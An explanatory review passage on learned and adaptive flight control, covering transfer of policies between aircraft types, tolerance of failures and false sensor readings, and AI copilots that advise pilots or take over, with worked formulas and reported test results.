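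Some of the real quadrotors also bobbed slowly up and down. Eschmann and colleagues suspect that the speed readings arrived late, and they reproduced the motion in simulation with a delay of 10 to 30 milliseconds. The approach is naturally vulnerable to this because a late reading makes the aircraft look slower to respond than it is. A sensor fault can therefore cause a wrong estimate of how the aircraft responds.

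*RAPTOR*'s results most likely differ from those of the drone study above because of the range of designs. In the drone study, a policy with a memory but no description succeeded with only 58% of four-rotor designs. All of *RAPTOR*'s training quadrotors were symmetrical with upright rotors, so its policy had far fewer possibilities to tell apart. Konstantaropoulos and colleagues also tried their own policy, with its description, on symmetrical quadrotors like these, and it succeeded with 96% of them. The two studies also trained their policies differently, so the results don't show which method is better, and a policy could use both.

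The fighter and drone policies were all trained in simulators rather than on human demonstrations, and none of these studies shows transfer between crewed airliners. The 2021 tests of the Intelligent Autopilot System do not show it either, since they covered only one simulated aircraft type.

The drone results may not scale up to airliners. A drone policy can make a poor first guess and correct it within a fraction of a second, and a crash in a laboratory does little harm. An airliner responds much more slowly, so a policy would probably need longer to collect the same amount of evidence about its behaviour. The worst place to collect it is just above the runway, where a wrong guess does the most harm.

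### From a simulated F-16 to another fighter with one demonstration

Goktas Sever and colleagues did start from human flying. They needed a stand-in for a test pilot that would keep working as engineers changed an aircraft's design, without new demonstrations after every change. They had a few demonstrations from pilots of a Turkish Aerospace Industries aircraft, which they call the target. They could use the target's simulator only as a black box, sending in control movements and getting back readings. For the F-16, they had an open simulator that could produce as much data as they wanted.

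The controller that produced the 39,480 rows of F-16 data described earlier solves the aircraft's equations of motion to find the control positions that would produce a given rotation. It can't do this for an aircraft whose equations are unknown, which is why a learned policy was worth developing.

Goktas Sever and colleagues trained a neural network on these rows to fly two manoeuvres, the Split-S and the chandelle (a climbing turn that reverses the aircraft's direction). The network received the last 50 rows before each decision. With plain cloning, the aircraft drifted off the manoeuvre, as the theory of compounding errors predicts, so the team used a modified version of DAgger.

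In this version, the copy flies as long as the aircraft's rotation about all three axes stays close enough to the pilot's. If it strays too far on any axis, the controller takes over. The program adds both the copy's and the controller's commands to the training data, so the copy's own commands count as good examples while the aircraft is within the limits, and the controller's corrections provide the other examples.

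Pilots did not have to label anything, which spared them the awkward task of moving a disconnected stick. But the network's examples of how to recover therefore came from the controller rather than from a pilot. The pilots contributed only the shape of the manoeuvre.

The table shows the typical error in the rate of rotation, in degrees per second. Each value is the square root of a mean squared error that Goktas Sever and colleagues report.

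| Policy | Simulated aircraft | Split-S | Chandelle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | F-16 | 22.5 | 7.0 |
| One round of modified DAgger | F-16 | 7.1 | 8.0 |
| Two rounds | F-16 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Adjusted with one demonstration | Target | 4.1 | 8.6 |

The extra training clearly improved the Split-S. The chandelle got slightly worse after one round and then improved, although Goktas Sever and colleagues describe every round as an improvement.

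To adapt the policy to the target aircraft, the researchers froze about 90% of the network's parameters, which they believed held general knowledge of how aircraft move. They retrained the other 10% on a single pilot demonstration with 669 rows of data. The retrained policy flew both manoeuvres in the target's simulator, even though the two aircraft differ considerably in how they fly and how their controls respond.

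One demonstration is very little data, so this is the study's most encouraging result for anyone hoping to reuse a pilot's recorded skill. But the test was easy in one respect, because the policy started each manoeuvre at 750 feet per second and 15,000 feet, where the pilot's demonstration had started. A policy that had largely memorized that flight could have scored well. The F-16 data covered a range of speeds and altitudes, and the study doesn't show whether the adjusted policy could still fly across that range in the target aircraft.

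The policy retained little tolerance for a change in weight. When the researchers made the target aircraft heavier, the policy began both manoeuvres smoothly but failed to complete them. A heavier aircraft generally has more inertia, so the same elevator movement produces less pitch acceleration and the aircraft pitches more slowly than the manoeuvre requires. The study doesn't say how much weight they added, which makes it hard to judge how sensitive the policy was to weight.

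They fixed the problem with reinforcement learning. They left the existing policy unchanged and trained a second network to add a correction:

command = existing policy's command + 0.1 × correction

The factor of 0.1 kept the correction small, so the new network couldn't override what the old one had learned. The new network gained points for every moment in flight and lost points for straying from the pilot's rates of rotation, and a large deviation ended the attempt. After one to two hours of training, the combined policy completed both manoeuvres in the heavier aircraft without another demonstration. Goktas Sever and colleagues show the flight paths but give no error figures for this step.

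This last step fits poorly with their reason for using the F-16. They wrote that reinforcement learning on the target aircraft is often impractical, but then used it on a heavier version of the target. That may be reasonable for engineers with a simulator and two hours to spare, but an aircraft in service gets lighter as it burns fuel, and its policy would have to handle the change without a pause for more training.

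A policy transferred to another fighter after one new demonstration, but it needed further training when that fighter's weight changed. All the results come from simulators, and they don't show that a policy can fly a new type without preparation.

### ALIAS and the removable copilot

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) approached the problem of many aircraft types from the hardware side. When it announced its Aircrew Labor In-Cockpit Automation System (ALIAS), DARPA (2014) noted that upgrading the electronics and software of a military aircraft can cost tens of millions of dollars. It wanted a removable kit that would add a high level of automation to existing aircraft. DARPA's programme overview, *Aircrew Labor In-Cockpit Automation System*, describes a system meant to support a whole mission from takeoff to landing, including when equipment fails, and to let aircraft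 fly with fewer crew.

Two companies built competing versions. Aurora Flight Sciences put a robot in the cockpit. Duke University's *Task Allocation for ALIAS (Automated Labor In-Cockpit Automation System)* compares it to R2-D2 and places one human pilot beside it. Duke's job was to work out how to divide tasks between the pilot and the robot. According to New Equipment Digest's *Robotic Co-pilot Demonstrated By Aurora Flight Sciences* (2016), Aurora had flown its system in a Cessna Caravan, had demonstrated its approach on a Diamond DA42, a light twin-engine plane, and was installing the system in a Bell UH-1 helicopter.

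DARPA's *ALIAS Pushes the Envelope on Aircraft Automation* (2016) lists successful flights in two Caravans and a DA42 among the results of the programme's second phase. DARPA chose the other company, Sikorsky, for the third phase. In October 2018 a pilot used ALIAS to fly an S-76B, a commercial helicopter, over a small crowd in Virginia. The helicopter landed in a field after adjusting to miss a vehicle, and later hovered motionless for several minutes. DARPA (2018) says the pilot gave commands through a tablet and special hand controls that he had first used three days before. In February 2022 a Black Hawk helicopter fitted with Sikorsky's system flew with nobody on board.

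The list covers a wide range of real aircraft, including crewed ones, which are absent from the drone studies. But it combines the work of two companies, so it doesn't show that one system flew every type. It also isn't evidence of learning. DARPA calls the kit "tailorable", which suggests that engineers adjust it for each aircraft, and DARPA doesn't explain in its overview what they changed or whether any part of the system was learned from data.

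Installing one kit in many types saves work on hardware and on the pilot's controls, and it may let a pilot move between types with less training. It does not show that the software can fly a new type without retraining. To show that, a company would have to put the same software into an aircraft that nobody had tuned it for and report how well it flew from the first minute. If engineers write or adjust an inner loop for each type, the kit works more like *BVR Sim*, where the types share commands and people supply the knowledge of each aircraft.

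Aurora's work with an airliner was an even clearer case. Mobility Engineering's *DARPA's ALIAS Successfully Lands a Boeing 737 Simulator* reports that ALIAS landed a simulated 737-800NG by using the aircraft's own automatic landing system. The robot had to operate the cockpit correctly, which is useful if a pilot is incapacitated, but the landing system already accounted for how a 737 responds to its elevator. Merlin's claim that its system suits many aircraft raises the same question of how much work each new type takes.

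## Handling weather, failures and false readings outside the training data

Even an aircraft of the type a policy was trained on can behave in unfamiliar ways. A gust may be stronger than any in the training data, a rudder may jam, or ice may block the speed sensors, as it did on Air France flight 447. A policy that handles the gust well may still fail when the sensors are blocked.

### Gusts, jammed surfaces and false readings

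A gust pushes the aircraft off its path but leaves its controls and instruments working. The error appears in the next observation, and the policy can correct it if the control surfaces have enough power. Baomar and Bentley tested this ability with simulated landings in a 50-knot wind.

A jammed rudder or ice on the wings changes how the aircraft responds. The readings are still accurate, but an action that was right in training may now be too weak, too strong or in the wrong direction. Feedback prompts another correction whenever an error remains, but this helps only if the surfaces that still move can make that correction.

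With a false reading, the feedback itself is wrong. Suppose the pitch sensor has a constant error, called a bias:

reported pitch = true pitch + bias

A controller with an integral term keeps correcting until the reported pitch equals the target, so the aircraft settles at:

true pitch = target − bias

If the target pitch is 3 degrees and the sensor reads 2 degrees too high, the aircraft settles at 1 degree. A controller that quickly corrects for gusts will also quickly reach this wrong pitch, so good results in rough weather are weak evidence that it can handle false readings.

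In *Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Neumark (2025) tested three controllers on a simulated Cessna Citation II business jet with a pitch reading that was off by about a quarter of a degree. None could compensate, because they had no information for estimating the bias. The tracking score didn't reveal the bias either, because Neumark calculated it from the reported pitch. One policy's measured error averaged 5.8% of the commanded pitch with sensor noise and bias, and 5.9% without them.

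According to Neumark, an earlier Delft controller, also trained by reinforcement learning, coped with gusts, icing and a jammed rudder in simulation. *Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault Tolerant Flight Control* (2022) describes that controller and assumes ideal sensors in its simulation. Neumark mentions that tracking hardly got worse in a further test with noisy, biased sensors, but a small constant bias is a much milder fault than a blocked speed sensor.

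### A drone with a jammed rudder

A policy that knows which surface has jammed can change how it flies. In *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Marquis and Farhood (2026) compared two ways of using this information. They trained their policies by reinforcement learning in a simulator, without human demonstrations.

The simulator modelled the CZ-150, a small fixed-wing drone, using aerodynamics that the researchers had identified from experiments. They added wind, turbulence, sensor noise, short control delays and random errors in the aerodynamics. Some training flights had no failures, while in others the left aileron, right aileron or rudder was stuck, either from the start or from a random moment. The stuck surface sat at its centre, or at 25% or 50% of its maximum deflection to either side. Marquis and Farhood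 left out larger deflections because the drone might not have enough control left to follow its path.

Six numbers told the policy which surface had failed and where it was stuck. The simplest way to use them is to add them to the observation. A unit in the network's first layer then outputs:

tanh(w · o + v · λ + c)

Here o is the rest of the observation, λ is the list of six numbers, w and v are lists of weights, and c is a constant. The failure can only add to or subtract from the sum inside the brackets. Later layers can use this change to make the reaction to the same tracking error stronger or weaker, but the network must use the same weights for every failure.

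The alternative is a second, smaller network, called a hypernetwork, which takes the six numbers and adjusts the main network. In a version called FiLM, each unit outputs:

tanh(s × (w · o + c) + t)

The hypernetwork sets s and t for each failure, so it can directly strengthen or weaken the unit's response to the observation. Another version, LoRA, makes limited changes to the weights themselves.

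The researchers tested the best policy of each design on 1,000 flights with stuck surfaces and 1,000 with a failure absent from training. In the new failure, a surface jumped by itself to a new position every 0.2 to 1.0 seconds, for one to ten seconds. The table gives the results for the rudder, whose failure was the hardest of the three to handle. Each figure is the drone's largest distance from its path during a flight, in metres.

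| Policy | Stuck rudder, average | Stuck rudder, worst flight | Moving rudder, average | Moving rudder, worst flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure added to the observation | 11.6 | 36.8 | 79.4 | 159.9 |
| FiLM | 9.6 | 21.3 | 18.7 | 26.7 |
| LoRA | 9.7 | 21.6 | 20.1 | 29.9 |

All three policies handled a stuck rudder, but the simplest one did far worse when the rudder moved. The gap was much smaller with a moving aileron, where the simplest policy averaged 11 to 15 metres and the others 7 to 10. Marquis and Farhood suggest that the simplest policy had less practice with the rudder, because the drone has two ailerons and so training included twice as many aileron failures.

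The advantage depended on design details. In reinforcement learning, a separate network often estimates future scores during training. When the researchers didn't also connect that network to a hypernetwork, FiLM's average error with a moving rudder rose from 18.7 to 43.7 metres. One LoRA policy of intermediate size went more than 150 metres off its path, although a smaller and a larger one both did well. The sizes performed much more alike with a stuck rudder, so a designer who tested only with a stuck rudder could easily pick a bad version without noticing.

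The new failure also resembled those in training because, at any moment, the moving rudder looked like a stuck one, usually within the range of positions used in training. The six numbers also always gave its current position correctly. Marquis and Farhood assume that position sensors on the surfaces would supply this information. They didn't test a wrong failure report, which could make a policy compensate for a jam that doesn't exist. They plan flight tests.

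### NASA's adaptive F-15

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project tried a different approach on a heavily modified F-15. The controller adjusted itself in flight without having to identify what had failed. It did not learn from pilots' demonstrations or by trial and error in a simulator.

A simple mathematical model calculated how a healthy aircraft should respond to the pilot's stick. A conventional controller worked out the surface movements needed to produce that response, and a PID controller corrected what was left of the error. Small neural networks for pitch, roll and yaw then added corrections of their own. Each network multiplied its inputs by adjustable weights and added up the results. Every 0.0125 seconds, it changed the weights in proportion to the error and the inputs:

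change in weight = −G × (Z × B + L × |Z| × W) × 0.0125

Z is a measure of the error, B is the input, W is the current weight and G is the learning rate. The term with L pulls the weight towards zero so that it doesn't grow without limit.

Flights began in early 2006 with two simulated failures. In one, engineers changed how the canards (small wings near the front) moved as the nose rose, which made the aircraft less stable. In the other, they froze the left stabilator, one of the two movable tail surfaces that provide most of the control in pitch and roll.

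In *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007) report that with the stabilator frozen, a pitch command produced half the expected turning force and caused more roll than pitch. In a simplified picture, the pitch network could restore the response by learning to double the command. This would also double the unwanted roll, so the roll network would have to learn to cancel it at the same time.

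The networks considerably improved pitch control after the canard failures. With the frozen stabilator, pitch response generally improved, but the aircraft became prone to pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft and make it swing more. Two test pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on a ten-point scale, where lower is better. Burken, Hanson and colleagues, in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, report an average rating for precise tracking of 4 without adaptation and 5 with it. One pilot's rating went from 4 to 7. The researchers caution that a definitive rating would need more data, but adaptation did not help the pilots with this failure in these tests.

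Burken and colleagues attributed much of the problem to one of the networks' inputs, the output of the PID controller. The PID controller calculated this output from the same error that drove the learning, so the output and the error usually had the same sign, and the weight on that input kept growing in one direction. The larger weight made the controller react more strongly. Because its commands arrived 50 to 63 milliseconds late, the stronger reactions caused oscillations, which produced more error and made the weight grow faster.

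One safeguard made matters worse. To stop the networks from adapting to small errors, engineers had them ignore any error below 120% of the level seen in simulations of a healthy aircraft. Those limits didn't suit the damaged aircraft. In one flight, part of the roll network did most of its adapting in the first few seconds after the failure and barely adjusted when the oscillation began later.

The team removed the troublesome input, simplified the limits and slowed the learning. Burken and colleagues report that in later flights with control-surface failures, the new version performed significantly better than both the old version and the non-adaptive controller. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) describes a successor project from 2009 that aimed for adaptive controllers that engineers could check thoroughly for safety.

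The F-15's networks learned about damage from errors in the readings, so they did not protect against false readings. By the formula above, a biased sensor would change the networks' weights just as a real fault would.

### From simulator to aircraft

A system trained in a simulator will meet unfamiliar conditions in a real aircraft, because the two never match exactly. In the F-15 tests, a simplified model predicted most of the measured responses fairly well, but was less accurate about how much the aircraft pitched when the pilot moved the stick sideways. Sensors and motors add further differences, because readings arrive late and control surfaces take time to reach the commanded position.

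Neumark tested in simulation how well policies cope with such differences. He used reinforcement learning to train them to control pitch in a simplified model of the Citation with a slight lag in the elevator. He then moved them to a more detailed simulator, which stood in for the real jet, and added sensor noise, bias, delays and a limit of 20 degrees per second on the elevator's speed.

The table compares a policy with a memory of earlier readings, a policy without one, and a conventional controller. Error is the average difference between commanded and reported pitch, as a percentage of the average commanded pitch. Elevator activity is how fast the commanded elevator position changes, in radians per second. Neumark counted a controller as adequate if its error was below 10% and its elevator activity was below 0.1 radians per second.

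| Controller | Error in training conditions | Error in full test | Elevator activity in training conditions | Elevator activity in full test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy with a memory | 5.9% | 6.9% | 0.029 | 0.067 |
| Policy without a memory | 6.6% | 8.8% | 0.016 | 0.38 |
| Conventional | 4.6% | 71.3% | 0.026 | 0.27 |

The policy without a memory followed the commanded pitch but moved the elevator constantly. Neumark argues that it responds to every flicker in a reading as if it were a real change because it cannot compare the reading with earlier ones, as a policy with a memory can. On a real aircraft, this constant movement would cause vibration and wear.

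The comparison puts the conventional controller at a disadvantage. Neumark deliberately ignored the elevator's speed limit when tuning the controller, because allowing for it would have required entirely different settings. Without the limit, but with every other difference still present, the controller's error was only 5.1%, although it moved the elevator too much. The policies hadn't trained with the limit either, but they received the elevator's actual position as an input.

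Training was also unreliable. Neumark trained ten policies with memory, identical except for their random starting weights. Four met both thresholds at some point in the training conditions, and two did so with all the sensor and elevator effects added.

Switching to the detailed simulator made little difference by itself, because the Citation responds almost linearly in normal flight, so the full test mainly showed the effects of the sensors and the elevator. It covered one speed, weight and altitude, without turbulence. Neumark recommends testing near the stall, where a linear model is least accurate.

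A project called Have Remy moved learned policies for missile evasion from simulators to a real jet. Students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School worked on it with Lockheed Martin in 2025, according to the magazine Aerospace America. Lockheed Martin first trained dozens of policies in simple simulations with randomly varied conditions. If the variations are wide enough, the real aircraft should fall within them. The best policies moved on to increasingly realistic simulators, and at least five flew on the X-62A, a modified F-16, in about half a dozen flights. The crew took off by hand, switched a policy on, and took back control when the test ended or the aircraft exceeded its safety limits.

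Participants told the magazine that the method had worked. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) claims "robust sim-to-real transfer" over more than 100 test points. The company doesn't name its training method, though its use of billions of simulated missions suggests reinforcement learning. Neither account compares a manoeuvre in flight with the same manoeuvre in the simulator, so neither shows how much the two differed. On one flight, the policy surprised the crew by banking right and pushing the nose down to turn left. The transfer had partly failed unless the policy also turned this way in the simulator, in which case it had carried over an odd habit intact.

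Lockheed Martin's engineers also used their simulator to recreate the behaviour they saw in flight, then corrected and retested the software within hours. This could shrink the gap over time, but only for conditions the aircraft has already flown in.

### Recognizing unfamiliar readings

No amount of training covers everything, so a learned system also needs a way to recognize unfamiliar input, for instance so that a simpler backup can take over. One method measures how far an observation is from the training data. For two readings, a common measure is:

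D² = (x² − 2rxy + y²) / (1 − r²)

Here x and y are the distances of the two readings from their averages, in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between the readings. Suppose airspeed in the training data averaged 100 knots with a standard deviation of 10, and pitch averaged 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 2. Slow flight needs a higher nose, so r is negative, say −0.8. At 90 knots and 5 degrees, D² is about 1.1, which is ordinary. At 110 knots and 5 degrees, D² is 10, which is unusual, although each reading is common by itself.

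If the data follow a bell curve, an alarm set at D² = 10 would go off for 0.7% of ordinary observations, or about once every 15 seconds at ten observations a second. It could also go off during safe flying that the recordings lack, such as a fast climb at high power. The alarm could miss a speed sensor frozen at 100 knots, because that is the most common speed in the recordings.

Another method is to train several policies from different starting weights or different samples of the data, and raise an alarm when their commands disagree. The policies tend to disagree more where they had fewer examples. But policies trained on the same recordings can share a mistake. If they had all learned to turn at a certain fuel level, they would turn together at the wrong place and raise no alarm. Neumark's ten policies had the opposite problem. They performed very differently even in the conditions they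 had trained in, where an alarm would be useless.

Comparing sensors with one another is more promising for false readings, because they have to agree with the laws of physics. For an aircraft flying straight into the wind at low altitude:

expected airspeed = ground speed + headwind

In this invented example, satellite positioning gives a ground speed of 100 knots and the estimated headwind is 20 knots, so the airspeed sensor should read about 120. The system raises an alarm if the reading is more than 10 knots off. If the reading suddenly drops to 90, the difference is 30 knots and the alarm goes off.

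The same check can miss a slow fault. The wind changes during a flight, so the system has to update its estimate, and here it corrects a tenth of the difference every second. Now suppose the airspeed reading drifts upwards by 0.1 knots a second. The difference stops growing when the correction keeps up with the drift:

0.1 × difference = 0.1 knots, so the difference stays at 1 knot

The alarm never goes off. After five minutes, the sensor reads 30 knots too high. If the policy has held the reading at 120 knots, the true airspeed has fallen to 90 knots and the ground speed to 70. The system attributes the whole change to a headwind of about 50 knots, while the aircraft has moved closer to a stall.

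A sensor that measures the wing's angle to the oncoming air could expose this fault. At a fixed angle, lift grows with the square of the airspeed, so the wing produces (120 / 90)², or about 1.8 times, as much lift at 120 knots as at 90. To produce the same lift at 90 knots, it has to meet the air at a noticeably steeper angle. This check works only if the fault hasn't affected the angle sensor too, and ice could block both sensors.

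The alarm threshold is also a compromise between false alarms and slow detection. Suppose gusts make the difference vary with a standard deviation of 3 knots, and the system makes one independent check a second. A 10-knot threshold gives about three false alarms an hour and catches a sudden 12-knot fault on the first check 75% of the time. A 15-knot threshold gives one false alarm in nearly 500 hours but catches that fault on the first check only 16% of the time.

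These rates come from invented numbers, and real ones would have to come from tests. Marquis and Farhood avoid the need to detect failures by giving their policies a correct description of each one. Lockheed Martin mentions software that monitors whether a policy flies as it did in simulation, but gives no rate of missed faults or false alarms. A useful test would report separate results for sudden faults, slow drifts and faults shared by several sensors. The airspeed check above would catch every sudden 30-knot error but miss the slow one, and a single detection rate would hide that difference.

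## Copilots that advise the pilot or step in when needed

An alarm about a faulty sensor or an unfamiliar situation helps only if the right action follows. A copilot can advise the pilot, who then decides what to do, or it can step in and act itself. Evaluators need to know whether pilots make better decisions with the advice than without it. If the copilot can step in, they also need to know how often it takes the controls from a pilot who was flying well.

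### From a warning to a recommendation

*LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for a simulated Airbus A320neo in enough detail to follow a warning through to the pilot's decision. The assistant uses GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, so it did not learn by copying pilots.

In one scenario, two hydraulic pumps fail on final approach to Seattle in poor weather. The aircraft's master warning comes on and a screen lists the failures. The warning also activates the assistant, which until then only monitors the aircraft. A plug-in sends the failure messages and flight readings to a server, which adds the runways and weather at nearby airports and searches the aircraft's manuals. The language model receives all of this with an instruction to be concise, and its answer appears in a window in the cockpit. It advises continuing the landing because more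 systems could fail if the flight goes on. The pilot can ask follow-up questions before deciding what to do.

The search works by turning text into numbers. The researchers cut the manuals into short, overlapping passages and used a second model to convert each one into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. The software converts the warning in the same way and fetches the ten closest passages. A common measure of closeness is:

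similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here a and b are the two lists, and the result is 1 when they point in the same direction. Real lists are much longer, but suppose they are (0.9, 0.1) for the warning, (0.8, 0.3) for a passage on hydraulic pumps and (0.1, 0.9) for a passage on cabin lights. The similarities are 0.97 and 0.22, so the software fetches the passage on pumps. A passage on the failure of one pump might score almost as high as a passage on the failure of two, even if the manual prescribes different actions.

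Schlichting and colleagues asked three professional pilots to fly this scenario and another with a suspected fuel leak. All three liked how the assistant compared nearby airports and wanted to talk to it instead of typing. Pilots who followed its advice resolved the problem sooner. But the study had few pilots and didn't randomly assign who followed the advice, so this isn't evidence that the advice made them safer, and the researchers don't claim it is.

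### Trials in the air

The same Stanford laboratory then tested an assistant in a real cockpit with the US Air Force Test Pilot School. Beach reports in *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* that the assistant runs on an iPad and searches manuals and checklists for guidance within seconds. Twenty-four test-pilot students flew a Learjet 25, a small business jet, through two test scenarios, once without the assistant and once with it. The team wanted to learn how the assistant affected the students' workload, decisions and ability to diagnose confusing failures.

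This kind of comparison could show whether advice helps, but how much it shows depends on details that are still missing. If every pilot flew without the assistant first, the second flight could be better because of practice alone. Studies usually avoid this problem by having half the pilots start with the assistant. Test pilots are also unusually skilled, so an average pilot might gain more from the advice or be worse at spotting its mistakes.

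FlightGlobal reported in early 2026 that the trial's results were still under analysis, and Beach says the same. No paper with the results seems to have appeared since. The laboratory has meanwhile built a new version that talks to pilots and can process images.

DARWIN, a European research project, tested a digital copilot in May 2025. *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted*, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), describes four flights with four test pilots in a Pipistrel Panthera, a four-seat light aircraft. The pilots acted out several emergencies. When a pilot pretended to be drowsy, the system gave escalating alerts and took over some tasks. When a pilot pretended to be incapacitated, it started an emergency landing procedure. If a passenger was sick, it could suggest a diversion or contact air traffic control.

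DLR calls the trials successful but gives no figures for workload, response times or errors, and doesn't explain how the partners built the system. Acted drowsiness is also an easy test, because a real system must tell a sleepy pilot from one looking down at a chart. A related European project, JARVIS, used eye tracking in a simulator to study its own assistant. CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* says the results will show how the assistant affects workload.

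Beacon AI, a Californian start-up, has put its portable assistant, Murdock, on military aircraft in regular service. The system made five flights on three KC-46A tankers in August and September 2026, totalling 20 hours. It reads data from the aircraft's electronics but cannot move the controls. These details come from a company statement reported in Anews' *US Air Force tests AI-powered pilot assistant aboard military aircraft* (2026).

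Murdock guides crews through checklists for taxiing and takeoff, helps plan routes and checks for crew fatigue, according to *스타워즈 R2-D2 현실화?*, an article in the South Korean newspaper 세계일보. The article says the tests used three types of tanker and transport aircraft, but Beacon AI says they used three aircraft of one type. Neither account explains how the company built the system or gives a measure of whether crews did better with it.

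Twenty hours is enough to find out whether the equipment works and whether crews find it a nuisance, but accidents are far too rare to measure a change in them in that time. Staged emergencies can provide evidence much sooner, because researchers can count errors and time responses on every flight. The Stanford team set out to collect that kind of evidence, which would be more informative than many more hours of uneventful flying.

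### When the advice is wrong

A simulator experiment in *A Pilot Study*, by Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, shows how an assistant could make an emergency worse. In the simulator, 23 volunteers flew a Beech G36, a single-engine aeroplane, out of Telluride, an airport in the Colorado mountains. The air was hot and thin, the aircraft was at its maximum weight, and the conditions resembled those of two real accidents.

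One group could question Claude 3 Opus, an older language model that could search a library including the aircraft's handbook. The other group had LISA, a program that uses rules and machine learning to compare the state of the aircraft with past accidents. LISA gave short warnings without being asked.

On the first flight, the engine did not produce full power. The only clue was an engine speed of 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of at least 2,650, and the right decision was to abandon the takeoff. Every pilot in the language-model group took off and crashed, while 80% of the LISA group passed. On the second flight, the engine worked normally. All the pilots with LISA climbed safely over the mountains, compared with 36% of the language-model group.

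Only two of the eleven pilots in the language-model group consulted the model on the second flight. It gave both of them wrong advice about the flaps, and both crashed. Most training aircraft take off better with the flaps slightly extended, but the G36's handbook specified flaps up in these conditions. The handbook was in the model's library, so a model can still answer incorrectly when it has been given the right document.

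Arnold and colleagues say the advice contributed to the two crashes. The numbers can't establish this, because five of the nine pilots who didn't consult the model also crashed. If seven of eleven pilots were going to crash anyway, the chance that any two of them would both be among the seven is:

(7 / 11) × (6 / 10) = 0.38

The explanation is still plausible. Many pilots already believed that some flap would help, and the model's answer settled any doubts. These pilots were flying by hand, so their mistake was not caused by the loss of attention that can come with long supervision.

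LISA's results are impressive, but the scenario suited it. Two of the traps were the dangerous runway and the flap setting, and LISA warned pilots about both. A failure unlike the accidents in its records would be a harder test. Every group also had an assistant, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap between groups came from LISA's help and how much from any distraction or bad advice in the other group.

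Newer models make similar mistakes. *AeroCopilotBench* gave 12 of them 73 emergency tasks in two simulated light aircraft, with the model acting as the pilot monitoring. A run succeeded only if the model reached every goal in the aircraft's handbook without breaking a safety rule. The best model, GPT-5.6-sol, succeeded in 72.6% of its runs and broke a safety rule in only 2.7%. In two-thirds of all failed runs, the model achieved the most important goals but missed other required steps.

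Each model attempted every task three times, and GPT-5.6-sol succeeded all three times on 39 of the 73 tasks. If every task had been equally hard for it, its overall success rate of 72.6% would have led to three successes on about 28 tasks (0.726³ × 73). Some tasks were therefore consistently harder for it, and designers can find and restrict those. Models also skipped steps that they had performed in another run of the same task, and these lapses are harder to predict.

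The models had no handbook to search, so an assistant like Stanford's might do better. But *AeroCopilotBench* also found that several models justified wrong actions with reasons that make sense for aircraft in general but conflict with the handbook for the specific type. The model that gave the flap advice at Telluride made the same kind of mistake even though it had the handbook.

### A copied instructor that spots students' errors

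Behavioural cloning can also provide a standard against which to judge a pilot. The training tool by Guevarra, Das and colleagues, developed at the University of Alberta with a company called Delphi Technology, uses its clone of expert pilots in this way. The student flies the simulator, and the clone receives the same readings and calculates what an expert would do. Guevarra and colleagues compare the two at each moment:

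|clone's pitch command − student's pitch command| ≥ D₁

|clone's roll command − student's roll command| ≥ D₂

The vertical bars mean the size of the difference, and the user sets the limits D₁ and D₂. The team chose what to look for by recording poor student flights and asking pilots to criticize them. A large difference in pitch corresponds to failing to hold altitude and airspeed, and a large difference in roll corresponds to overshooting the target heading. When either difference passes its limit, a small display shows one line for the student's control position and another for the clone's. The student can correct the error by bringing the lines together.

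Suppose the limit on the difference in roll input is 0.2, the clone moves the stick to −0.30 and the student has it at −0.05. The difference is 0.25, so the display appears. It would appear even if the student were going to make the same correction a fifth of a second later. Requiring the difference to last for a moment would prevent this but would delay feedback.

Distribution shift is a more serious problem, because poor students get into situations that experts avoid. The experts in the recordings started within 30 degrees of their target heading. A student who is 60 degrees off especially needs help, but the clone has no examples of being that far off, so its command may be wrong. A human instructor would notice a wrong command, but a beginner might not.

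Guevarra and colleagues left the effect on students for future work, so whether the tool teaches anyone to fly better is unknown. It is still a sensible use of imitation, because the clone controls nothing and a bad suggestion in a simulator wastes some of a student's time and causes some confusion.

### Air-Guardian

In *Towards Cooperative Flight Control Using Visual-Attention*, Yin, Chahine and colleagues (2022) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) present Air-Guardian, a system that also compares a person with a cloned expert but can take over the flying. They trained its neural network by behavioural cloning on two hours of expert flights through a simulated canyon, with obstacles to avoid and waypoints to reach. Air-Guardian compares what the pilot is looking at with the part of the image that matters most to the network.

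The pilot and the network receive the same image. An eye tracker records where the pilot is looking. The network calculates its own control command, and an algorithm called VisualBackProp works backwards through the network to find how much each pixel contributed. This produces an attention map, which the software reduces to a single point:

d = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here xᵢ is the position of pixel i and wᵢ is its weight in the map. The system then measures the distance between the network's point and the pilot's:

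I = 1 if ‖d_pilot − d_network‖ > limit, and otherwise I = 0

The pilot keeps control when I is 0, and the guardian steps in when I is 1. The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round, which would make the guardian take over when it and the pilot agreed, but the text makes clear that it should take over when they disagree.

The last step chooses the command u that goes to the aircraft. For one control at one moment, it minimizes:

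Q₁ × (u − u_pilot)² + I × Q₂ × (u − u_network)²

Q₁ and Q₂ set how much each command counts. Suppose the pilot's stick is at −0.2, the network's command is 0.6, Q₁ is 1, and Q₂ is 3. If I is 0, the best u is the pilot's −0.2. If I is 1, it is (−0.2 + 3 × 0.6) / 4 = 0.4, which is much closer to the network's command. In the simulator experiment, Yin and colleagues switched control completely between the pilot and the network.

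Reducing the map to its weighted centre can produce a point where there is nothing to see. If the network depends equally on a waypoint at position 20 and an obstacle at position 80, the centre is at 50. The copilot could then take control from a pilot who is looking straight at the obstacle, because the pilot's gaze is 30 away from that point. Yin and colleagues chose a type of network whose maps tend to highlight the waypoint clearly, which makes this error less likely but doesn't rule it out.

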